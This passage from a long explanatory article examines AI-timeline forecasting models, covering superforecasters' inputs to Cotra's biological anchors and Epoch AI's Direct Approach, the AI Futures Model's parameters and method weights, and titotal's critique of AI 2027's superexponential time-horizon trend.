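| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of these differences come from the wording of the questions. The tournament question was about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she estimated at two- to threefold. She also expected chips to become more efficient specifically at machine learning, which the tournament question didn't cover. On algorithms, the superforecasters predicted progress on one image-recognition benchmark and didn't make Cotra's allowance for slower progress towards transformative AI.

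The difference over spending is more substantial. Cotra asked how much a company would pay if it could see that a transformative model was within reach, then worked backwards to a growth rate. Many superforecasters started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. Their forecast therefore partly reflects their doubts about transformative AI, and they might have predicted more spending if they had accepted Cotra's compute requirement. A model that combines her requirement with their spending forecast may represent a future that none of them believed in.

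### What the model did with them

The next table gives the probability that the training run is affordable by each year. The "aggressive" and "conservative" rows use the ends of a 90% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median for each input.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
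| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 61% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Even the aggressive inputs gave lower probabilities than Cotra's. The experts' inputs were about an order of magnitude closer to hers than the superforecasters' were, but the two groups' results were mostly similar, except that the experts' aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability by 2050.

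*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* attributes most of the gap to the growth of spending and, after that, the fall in the price of computation. In the straight-line arithmetic for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the training run becomes affordable in 2043 with her 2020 inputs. Replacing only the doubling time of spending with the superforecasters' figure moves that date to 2056, and replacing only the halving time of prices moves it to 2054. Starting from a $35 million training run instead of a $1 billion one moves it to 2048.

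The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, but this doesn't change the date or offset their pessimism about money, because algorithms reach the anchor's thousandfold limit before 2043 at either speed. Their price for 2024 is also slightly lower than the one in Cotra's 2020 spreadsheet (the table of inputs has her 2022 correction), but this brings the date forward by less than two years.

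With all five inputs replaced, the date is about 2080, a delay of 37 years. The delays from changing each input separately add up to 26 years. The other 11 years come from interaction between the changes, since a smaller starting budget delays the date more when spending grows slowly and prices fall slowly.

### Why the direct answers were so different

In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters directly estimated the probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate was 3.8%. Cotra's model gave about 35% when run with superforecasters' inputs.

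Part of the difference could come from how the milestone was defined. In the survey, transformative AI meant AI that had led to a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous record. Cotra's model calculates when someone can afford a training run, which could happen years before output grows that fast. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, over three times their figure for transformative AI but still far below 35%.

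Answers from the tournament were higher again. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median date of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters also gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2100. Those figures are close to the model's 20% and 61%, but the milestones are too different for the comparison to show much.

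A difference in who answered is a weaker explanation. More than twice as many superforecasters took the survey as had answered the input questions, so the survey group could have been more sceptical. But on the question about 15% growth by 2100, which both the tournament and the survey asked, the median was 2.75% among the 34 superforecasters who answered in the tournament and 3% among the 78 in the survey. Restricting the model's inputs to people who also took the survey made almost no difference to its output.

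The answers were not fully consistent, which limits how precisely anyone can explain the gap. The survey respondents gave a slightly higher probability to 15% growth by 2070 than to the same event by 2100, even though growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. Hadshar also found that 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, although only 26% had given it at least an even chance by 2070.

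The remaining explanation is that the superforecasters didn't believe the model. Their comments during the tournament suggested that they would reject its assumptions. If transformative AI requires an affordable training run, and the chance of one by 2070 is 35%, then a 3.8% forecast implies only about a one-in-nine chance of transformative AI by that date if such a run becomes affordable. Someone could forecast 3.8% because they think computation isn't enough, or because they accept Cotra's equations but think AI needs far more computation than she did. The tournament results don't show which of these reasons applied, because nobody asked the superforecasters to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need.

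### Whose inputs were better

Hadshar compared the arguments on both sides and expected Cotra to be closer on four of the five inputs, but thought Cotra had underestimated the fifth, algorithmic progress. Hadshar's compromise put the largest training run of 2025 at $650 million, doubling every three years, with algorithms halving the requirement every 1.3 to 2.3 years. With those inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of an affordable run by 2050, slightly above Cotra's figure. Hadshar worked with the institute that ran the tournament, so any resulting bias would more likely have favoured the superforecasters.

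Early evidence supported that judgement on spending. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, cost about $50 million in 2022. That was more than the superforecasters predicted for 2024, and the training took place before they submitted their final forecasts. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of FLOP per dollar also fell outside their 90% interval and was much closer to Cotra's corrected figure. The superforecasters were closer on algorithms, but both sides predicted slower progress than Epoch AI estimated, which was a halving of the compute requirement every nine months.

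These comparisons leave out the compute requirement. Kokotajlo objected that it was by far the most important input, and that changing it alone gave him a median of about 2030. Hadshar accepted that someone with Kokotajlo's requirement could largely ignore the tournament's figures, but pointed out that those figures moved the median by 40 years for anyone who shared Cotra's requirement.

### The same forecasts in the Direct Approach model

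Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. A scaling law describes how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute grows. The Direct Approach extends that trend to the point where a judge would need a very long passage to tell the model's writing from a person's.

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress and the default values for all other inputs.

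| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Largest current training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 in the survey | – | 3.8% | 16% |

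(The page also gives 0.35–0.75 for Epoch AI's range of algorithmic progress. The tournament's ranges are 90% intervals and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

Spending growth again explained the largest part of the gap, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting budget had little effect on it. Hadshar averaged five runs for each result because the simulation gave slightly different answers every time, and discarded three results that fell after 2100 as probable glitches.

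The superforecasters' view of algorithmic progress was more optimistic than Cotra's but more pessimistic than Epoch AI's, although it came from the same tournament question in both comparisons. Their inputs produced a date of about 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in Epoch AI's, so a forecaster who accepted both models would still have had to explain a 25-year difference. The gap between the model's result (53%) and the superforecasters' direct answer (3.8%) was even larger than before.

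Epoch AI's defaults moved further away two months later, when its revised range for spending growth came to more than ten times the superforecasters'.

### Three people who share the equations

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all chose their own inputs to the AI Futures Model and know what each input does, so their disagreements should be much easier to trace than the superforecasters'. The table combines the inputs the AI Futures Project reported in August 2026 with the doubling times from its April update.

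| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon (April) | 4 months | 4.5 months | – |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Top researcher compared with a median one | about 4 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Adjustment outside the model | One month earlier | Later, for unknown errors and scarce data | Less confident, with a later median |
| Median for the Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

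Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, a small gap for this model. METR counted 33 parameters in it and found that changing one of them, the rate at which successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The published inputs explain only some of the 26 months. If AI needs ten more doublings at a constant rate, a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 adds five months. Research taste matters mainly after the Automated Coder arrives, so it can explain why the two men expect takeoffs of different lengths, but not much of the gap before that. Earlier in 2026, when Lifland's estimate for taste was 2.1, he calculated that using it in place of Kokotajlo's 3.0 lengthened Kokotajlo's takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years. He considered taste their most important disagreement about takeoff.

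Lifland thought his biggest difference with Kokotajlo over when the Automated Coder would arrive, apart from the model's explicit parameters, was one of intuition, which the model can't break down further. In a comment on AI Futures Project's blog, he wrote that Kokotajlo felt that extending recent progress in coding agents led to 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's own "vibes" suggested a longer wait.

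Adjustments made after running the model had also widened the gap in December 2025. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo moved his dates one year later than the model's, partly out of caution, and Lifland moved his about a year and a half later. These adjustments added roughly half a year to their disagreement.

Halstead made the most elaborate adjustments. He lowered the model's probabilities for the Automated Coder and changed the simulated takeoffs. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he gave each takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He also made a quarter of them last at least six months, in case real research has steps that the equations omit.

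Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model for eight months, but their dates did not converge. The gap was about two and a half years in December 2025, two in April and a little over two in August. Both expected waits shrank over that period, so Lifland's went from 1.7 times as long as Kokotajlo's to 2.7 times as long. A reader pointed out this kind of divergence in the comments on the August update by Lifland and colleagues. Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure, because waits of one day and ten days would call for much the same action, but he agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

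New evidence had a greater effect. By November, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress had led all three to think that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

### The 2023 dialogue without a common model

In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues talked for three hours to find the sources of their disagreement. Their median estimates for automating remote jobs were 4 years (Kokotajlo), 13 (Cotra) and 40 (Erdil), and nobody ran a model to explain them. The discussion identified several possible cruxes, but only one is a number that a user could enter directly into a model.

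| Possible crux | Who disagreed | Is it an input? |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation AI needs, and how much of its training must use long tasks | Kokotajlo and Cotra | Yes, in Cotra's model |
| Whether AI arrives before developers run short of chips to buy | Kokotajlo and Cotra | No, models calculate it from other inputs |
| How much it matters that AI is poor at learning unfamiliar skills | All three | Only indirectly, through the horizon length |
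| Whether unexpected delays add a few years or multiply the wait | Kokotajlo against Cotra and Erdil | No, forecasters adjust for it afterwards |
| Whether compute-based models capture what matters | Erdil against the others | No |

Kokotajlo and Cotra came closest to stating their disagreement in a model's terms when they discussed how far GPT-4 was from an AI that could work as a remote engineer at OpenAI. Kokotajlo doubted that the gap was four orders of magnitude of training computation, or ten years. Cotra thought those figures sounded roughly right. Four orders of magnitude take ten years only if computation grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At one order of magnitude a year, they take four years, which was Kokotajlo's median. If the two had used a shared model, each would have had to enter a growth rate, which would have shown whether they disagreed about the size of the gap,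 the growth rate or both.

The crux about chips concerned what the participants called a compute overhang, meaning that developers in 2023 could still enlarge their training runs quickly by spending more on existing chips. Cotra expected the largest runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would require new factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers before the slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Two people who differ slightly on how much compute is required can therefore differ greatly on dates, if one person's estimate falls before the slowdown and the other's falls after it.

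Cotra thought the difference between 25% and 50% was hard to argue about because it was only about one bit of evidence, which either person could easily have picked up somewhere.

The dispute about delays concerned Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought forecasters should multiply their expected wait to account for this. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans made of imagined steps. He said nobody halves the slope of a long-running exponential trend to allow for surprises. He had already doubled his shortest scenario, from 2025 to 2027, and didn't see why he should add another 15 years.

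Learning unfamiliar skills was the most promising crux between Erdil and the others because it came with a test. The test was whether an AI trained on platform games and visual novels could play a first-person shooter decently after about an hour. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards Cotra's view. Cotra would also shorten her forecast, but she didn't expect the ability to improve that much soon and thought developers could automate AI research without it. Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux for himself. In the compute-based models, such learning is at most a reason to choose a longer horizon, so a user who entered a new horizon length would still have to explain which observations justified it.

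### Forecasting each other's updates

At the end, the three tried a method that didn't require them to agree on any equations. Kokotajlo described a fast path to superintelligence in six stages. For each stage, all three gave their probability of AGI by 2027 if events had reached that point.

| Stage in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
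| 1. A better model that can use a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model that plays some new games at first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions use it as a coworker, and AI researchers' output doubles (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
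| 6. Superintelligence (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95%, which looked like the crux, depended partly on how he read stage 5. He took it to mean that AI could do basically all the work of running an AI company, while Cotra thought it covered only technical research, with people still managing. Erdil said that on her reading he might raise his probability only a little, or not at all. Agreeing on a definition of the milestone would have prevented this confusion, as it would have in the tournament.

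The answers also imply that evidence can widen a disagreement before narrowing it. Kokotajlo and Erdil started 44 percentage points apart, but would be 60 points apart at stage 4. Kokotajlo later judged that AI had roughly reached that stage, a few months behind his scenario.

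## Weights and switches for rival model structures

In 2023, Erdil gave compute-based models a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. These models have no input for that doubt, but a larger model could include it as a probability. Modellers can put a dispute about equations into numbers by taking a weighted average of the rival forecasts, letting users switch between sets of equations, or writing one general equation that reduces to each rival's at a particular setting.

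### Mixture weights

To build a mixture, a forecaster runs each structure separately and gives it a weight, usually the probability that it is the right one. The combined forecast is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability of arrival by year t under structure i, and the weights add up to one.

Suppose one model structure gives a 70% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gives 20%. A forecaster who weights them 0.6 and 0.4 gets 42% + 8% = 50%. Another who reverses the weights gets 28% + 12% = 40%. The 10-point gap is the difference in their weights (0.2) times the difference between the structures (50 points). If the structures gave 50% and 45%, the same disagreement about weights would produce a gap of only one point.

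Cotra's 2020 forecast was a mixture of biological anchors. The table combines the weights listed in Epoch AI's explainer with the dates from the straight-line arithmetic, which treats each anchor as a single number.

| Anchor | Weight | Run affordable in | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2028 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 15% | 2035 | 20% |
| Genome | 10% | 2042 | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2043 | 60% |
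| Long horizon | 20% | 2063 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | late 2070s | 90% |
| All anchors too low | 10% | – | – |

The running total passes 50% in 2043. (Cotra's own median was later, partly because each of her anchors covers a wide range of requirements.) If a user moves 15 points of weight from the medium horizon to the long one, the total reaches only 45% in 2043 and the median moves to 2063. Moving the same 15 points to the short horizon instead leaves the median at 2043 but raises the chance by 2035 from 20% to 35%. People who disagree about weights should therefore compare probabilities for particular years as well as medians.

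If the last 10% adds nothing to the chance of arrival this century, the forecast probability of arrival by 2100 can't exceed 90%, whatever the user enters for prices or spending.

### Rival hypotheses or repeated measurements

The researcher David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020 and objected to averaging its frameworks. In the summary quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he argued that the frameworks all measure the same thing, so averaging them discards the information that they should agree. He argued that someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity should instead multiply the probability distributions together and rescale the result.

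The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one framework's estimate of the requirement is a bell curve centred on 10³¹ FLOP and another's is centred on 10³⁷, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging the curves produces two humps, at 10³¹ and 10³⁷. Multiplying them produces a single hump at 10³⁴, although each framework gave only about a 0.1% chance of a requirement that far from its centre.

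Roodman acknowledged that such results look weird. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, not to rely on a mechanical calculation. He preferred a single framework with two levels of training, in which training one network corresponds to an animal's learning during its life, and researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution.

Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about the first transformative model. That model can't have both a short and a long horizon, so multiplying those two distributions would be meaningless. This seems right for Cotra's report, since she defined each weight as the probability that an anchor was correct. Multiplication would make sense if the distributions came from several sources of information about the same requirement.

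Another commenter pointed out that structures can also describe separate thresholds. If passing either is enough, the arrival date is the earlier of the two dates, and if AI must pass both, it is the later. With a 70% chance of passing one by 2030 and an independent 20% chance of passing the other, the chance of arrival by then is 76% if either is enough and 14% if both are required. Neither calculation uses weights, so people need to agree on how the structures are related before they argue about their weights.

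### The weights of August 2026

The AI Futures Model has three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, which extrapolate coding uplift, time horizons and revenue. Each author now chooses how to weight them.

The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight for two reasons. It has a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of the matching time horizon or revenue. It also thinks that uplift minus 1 comes closer than time horizons to growing exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

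Kokotajlo gave uplift a weight of 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted his forecast page in a comment to the AI Futures Project. Time horizons and revenue shared the other half. With the uplift method alone, his median for the Automated Coder was October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. His published median of November 2027 was one month earlier than the mixture's, which implies December 2027 for the mixture. Putting all the weight on uplift would have made his model's median about two months earlier. Because the three methods gave similar dates, a dispute about their weights would have had little effect on the median.

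Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because the methods agreed. The mixture formula can't justify this, since the average of three identical forecasts is the same forecast. The extra confidence requires Roodman's kind of reasoning, which fits these methods better than it fits Cotra's anchors because all three methods estimate the same quantity. If the methods' errors were independent and equally large, multiplying their three bell-shaped distributions would produce one 58% as wide as each. The true gain in confidence is smaller because the same people guessed all the inputs.

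The methods also share most of their equations, since they differ mainly in how they set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Halstead noted that the forecasts of computing power and other resources, which affect all three methods, had not changed since December. The August update by Lifland and colleagues removed an approximation that ignored the help AI already gives researchers. That approximation would have made the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder too early, probably whichever trend a user extrapolated.

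### Objections to weights

All of Cotra's anchors assumed algorithmic progress that was too slow, and this error distorted her forecast much more. Astral Codex Ten puts the assumed rate at roughly 30% a year, compared with an actual rate of about 200%. Changing the weights would have been a poor remedy. In the straight-line arithmetic, only the lifetime anchor gives a date before 2035, so a median of 2030 would require giving it at least half the weight instead of 5%, and the assumed rate of progress would still be wrong. Crox instead put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model, which has a similar compute requirement, and got 2030.

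The list of structures may also be incomplete. Cotra's last 10% partly allows for this, but the three weights in the AI Futures Model leave nothing for a method that nobody has thought of, so its authors allow for that outside the model. Halstead cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Adding a fourth structure with a weight of about 14%, no chance of arrival by 2030 and a one-in-five chance by 2035 would have almost the same effect, and would turn his caution into a claim that other people can dispute.

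A more basic objection is that weights don't correspond to anything measurable. METR can check an estimated doubling time against the next few AI models, but nobody can test by experiment whether a structure deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.4.

However, a forecaster who has stated a weight can still update it. In the first example, the structures gave 70% and 20% chances of arrival by 2030. If 2030 passes without the milestone, Bayes' rule reduces a weight of 0.6 on the faster structure to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36. The other forecaster's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the milestone does arrive by then, the weights rise to 0.84 and 0.70. One such observation doesn't end the disagreement, but both forecasters can calculate how much to change their weights. If the two structures gave the same forecast for 2030, the outcome would leave the weights unchanged.

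People can also criticise an explicit weight. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project gave revenue some weight in its overall judgement, without putting a number on it. The project estimated that revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but it wasn't clear what level of revenue would count as AGI. After revenue became a weighted part of the model, one reader argued that trial projects and financing deals could keep revenue rising while AI's abilities stood still. Another thought competition could hold revenue down while abilities rose. A reader who accepted either objection could reduce the weight on revenue and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

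### Switches

A switch gives one structure all the weight. The AI Futures Model, for example, lets users choose exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth in time horizons. Users can run the model at two settings and see by how many years the forecast changes, without estimating how likely either side of the dispute is to be right.

A program can also set the switch at random in each simulation, as Lifland's model for AI 2027 does, so that the combined results are a mixture from the rival structures.

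Settings with fixed positions can misrepresent people whose views lie between them. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the time needed for n doublings is

total time = first doubling × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

In the AI 2027 model, the trend took 37 months to reach Lifland's median requirement when each doubling was 10% shorter than the last, and 73 months when the doubling time was constant. The same formula gives 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter and 68 months if each is 1% shorter. If a switch offered only "constant" and "10% shorter", someone who expected a 1% reduction would have to pick one of them, and picking "10% shorter" because it is labeled "superexponential" would give a date more than two and a half years too early.

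The AI Futures Model avoids this because users can enter any ratio for the change from one doubling to the next, and a ratio of 1 gives exponential growth.

### A formula that contains the rivals

The same technique can represent a dispute about whether AI will ever do all coding tasks. In the AI Futures Model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve with a default ceiling of 105%, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the share would approach 100% but never reach it, and the Automated Coder would never arrive. Lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101%, with the curve's steepness unchanged, adds about 50% to the orders of magnitude of effective compute needed to go from automating half of coding tasks to automating all of them. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, called the default value somewhat arbitrary.

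Disputes about bottlenecks commonly use the constant-elasticity formula from economics. For research that needs labour L and computing power C, it is

Y = (aLʳ + (1 − a)Cʳ)^(1/r)

where Y is research output, a sets the importance of labour, and r describes how easily one resource can replace the other. If r is 1, they are perfect substitutes. As r approaches 0, the formula turns into LᵃC^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. At very negative values the resources become perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits output.

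Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to stall AI research can therefore use the same equation as someone who expects abundant AI labour to overcome the shortage, but with a different value of r. The table shows how much output rises when a is 0.5 and computing power stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | r approaches 0 | r = −0.15 | r = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
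| 100 times | 10 times | 6.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 23 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 102 times | 1.4 times |

The AI Futures Model sets r to about −0.15 for substitution between labour and computing power, and to −2 for substitution between coding tasks. Lifland rejected Cobb-Douglas for labour and computing power because it implies that infinite computing power would produce infinite progress with a fixed amount of labour. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, since unlimited computing power might produce superintelligence within weeks. Kwa added that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period, so the choice hardly affects the results. The table partly supports this, since output under Cobb-Douglas (r = 0) and r = −0.15 differs by about a tenth when labour rises tenfold, but by about a third when it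 rises a hundredfold.

Observations can rule out some values of r. Kwa (2026) applied the formula to coding and the rest of a researcher's work, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helped only with code, and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

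| r | Speed-up of coding | Time now spent coding | Increase in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| −1 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 0 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 0.67 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

Perfect complementarity is impossible under these assumptions because researchers would write only as much code as their other work could use. That work could at most double, even if coding took no time, so code output could not rise eightfold. The remaining values of r give very similar answers, so people who disagree about r could still agree that a researcher produces nearly three times as much.

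That robustness is partly a coincidence. Small changes in substitutability have almost no effect when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to the 8-fold rise considered here. Near the Cobb-Douglas case, changing the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), by 0.1 changes the estimated increase in output by about 0.2%. If code output had risen 64-fold, the same change would have had about fifty times the effect.

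The formula also cannot represent every model structure. Kwa tried a model with two kinds of code, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. This model gave an increase of 2.33 to 2.66 times, below the 2.75 to 2.91 times that the original formula gave for its more plausible values of r. A user who adjusted only r might have taken the formula's narrow range as the full uncertainty.

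## When the equations are the source of the disagreement

Readers who disliked the dates from AI 2027's timelines model could download its code and change the inputs. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected mainly to the equations. He questioned the shape of the time-horizon trend and its fit to past data, and found mismatches between the written supplement and the code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment the same day, and at length that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

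### A trend that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The supplement described its superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, only in words. titotal turned it into an equation, which is equivalent to

H(t) = H₀ ÷ (1 − αt/T)^k, with k = ln 2 ÷ ln(1/(1 − α))

H₀ is the horizon at the start, T is the length of the first doubling, and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If α is 0.1, k is about 6.6. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T/α. After that date the formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon, and when he entered 2030 he got a complex number with a negative real part.

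Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months. The table shows how many months the trend needs.

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 44 |
| 40 | 200 | 49 |
| No limit | Never finishes | 50 |

Going from 12 doublings to 20 means the required horizon is 256 times as long, or today's is 1/256 as long. This adds 40 months to the exponential trend but only eight to the superexponential one. Two people who use the superexponential trend and agree on T and α can therefore disagree widely about what AI can do now, or about what it needs to do, and still get nearly the same date.

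A Reddit user took this to an extreme by cutting the program's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. With Lifland's median requirement and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the change adds 36 doublings. Without counting any help from AI, these would add 13 years under the exponential trend and eight months under the superexponential trend.

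The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do, not on the date. If a doubling takes 5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the same rule implies that it takes about 40 months at a horizon of one millisecond. AI would then need 29 years to get from one millisecond to 15 minutes.

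The suggested adjustment to the doubling time deals with the nanosecond example, which describes a world with far weaker AI. It is less useful to people who accept the same measured doubling time but disagree about today's horizon, since they have no reason to change the doubling time. If they are 12 doublings from the milestone, halving the starting horizon delays their date by only 1.4 months without the adjustment, but by 5.6 months with it.

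### What an infinite horizon means

Some of the dispute comes from two meanings of "time horizon". titotal thought an infinite horizon was unreasonable because, taken literally, it means completing a task that would take a person forever. The AI Futures Project defines the horizon relative to people, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it succeeds often enough on tasks of every length that people can do. Others use the horizon to measure the intrinsic difficulty of tasks, such as the number of steps. On that view, some tasks will always be too hard, so the horizon stays finite.

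Lifland tested the human-relative definition by imagining human programmers sped up 100 times. If an ordinary programmer completes a task with probability p, a sped-up one has time for 100 attempts, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is above 80% whenever p is above 1.6%, provided the programmer can recognise a successful attempt. Lifland took this as support for infinite horizons, but the argument doesn't help determine how fast the doublings should shorten.

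A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog restated another argument as two straight lines that show performance against time spent on a task. The AI starts ahead, but people improve faster as they keep working, so their line eventually crosses the AI's. The crossing point is the AI's time horizon:

time horizon = AI's head start ÷ (human rate of improvement − AI's rate of improvement)

When the AI's rate catches up with the human rate, the lines no longer cross and the horizon is infinite. If the head start is fixed and the gap between the rates closes at a steady pace, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the last. But if the gap halves at regular intervals, it never closes, and the horizon grows exponentially. The argument therefore works only for people who already expect AI to catch up, and it doesn't justify choosing 10%.

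Lifland's own intuitions don't fit the equation either. His blind estimates implied that each doubling is 0.93 times as hard as the last when he compared hours with weeks, but 0.7 times as hard when he compared weeks with years. The model uses only one ratio. He looked for a better function that was about as simple, didn't find one, and settled on a median of 0.92.

The AI Futures Project now thinks that its original 45% probability of superexponential growth was too low. titotal still doubts that growth will be superexponential, partly because AI has far fewer examples of long tasks than short ones to learn from. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a user of the simulation code reports setting the probability to about zero. Lifland estimated that with the probability that low and his other choices unchanged, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be more than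 10%.

### Six trends through the same measurements

METR's data covered only 11 AI models, so very different trends could fit it. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that matched the existing data about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six trends that someone might defend, without endorsing any.

| Trend | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic's requirement) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland's requirement) |
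|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential trend, with AI assistance | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Replacing Jurkovic's requirement with Lifland's adds at most four years in any row where AI reaches both, while choosing a different row can move the date by about nine years or leave no date at all. In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters still expected even the easier Automated Coder milestone to be more than a year away. The first two trends were therefore too fast, unless Jurkovic's requirement was too low.

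The AI Futures Project agreed that many lines fit the data and said it liked this part of the critique. Lifland conceded that his choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but he thought that if growth is superexponential at all, titotal's gradual acceleration is less plausible.

### Running the model backwards

The program also had an equation for how much AI assistance speeds up research. To test it, titotal ran the simulation backwards from 2025. The equation implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. For earlier years, the equation gave speed-up factors below 1, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down.

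The AI Futures Project traced this to the bug that had moved its median by nine months. The corrected formula never gives a factor below 1, and its results for past years are close to what Lifland, Kokotajlo and four others estimated separately. The correction also made the superexponential trend fit METR's past measurements much better, though the exponential trend fit the earliest three worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good superexponential fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

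Moving the sliders would probably not have revealed the bug, because the values that users enter were as intended.

### The write-up and the program

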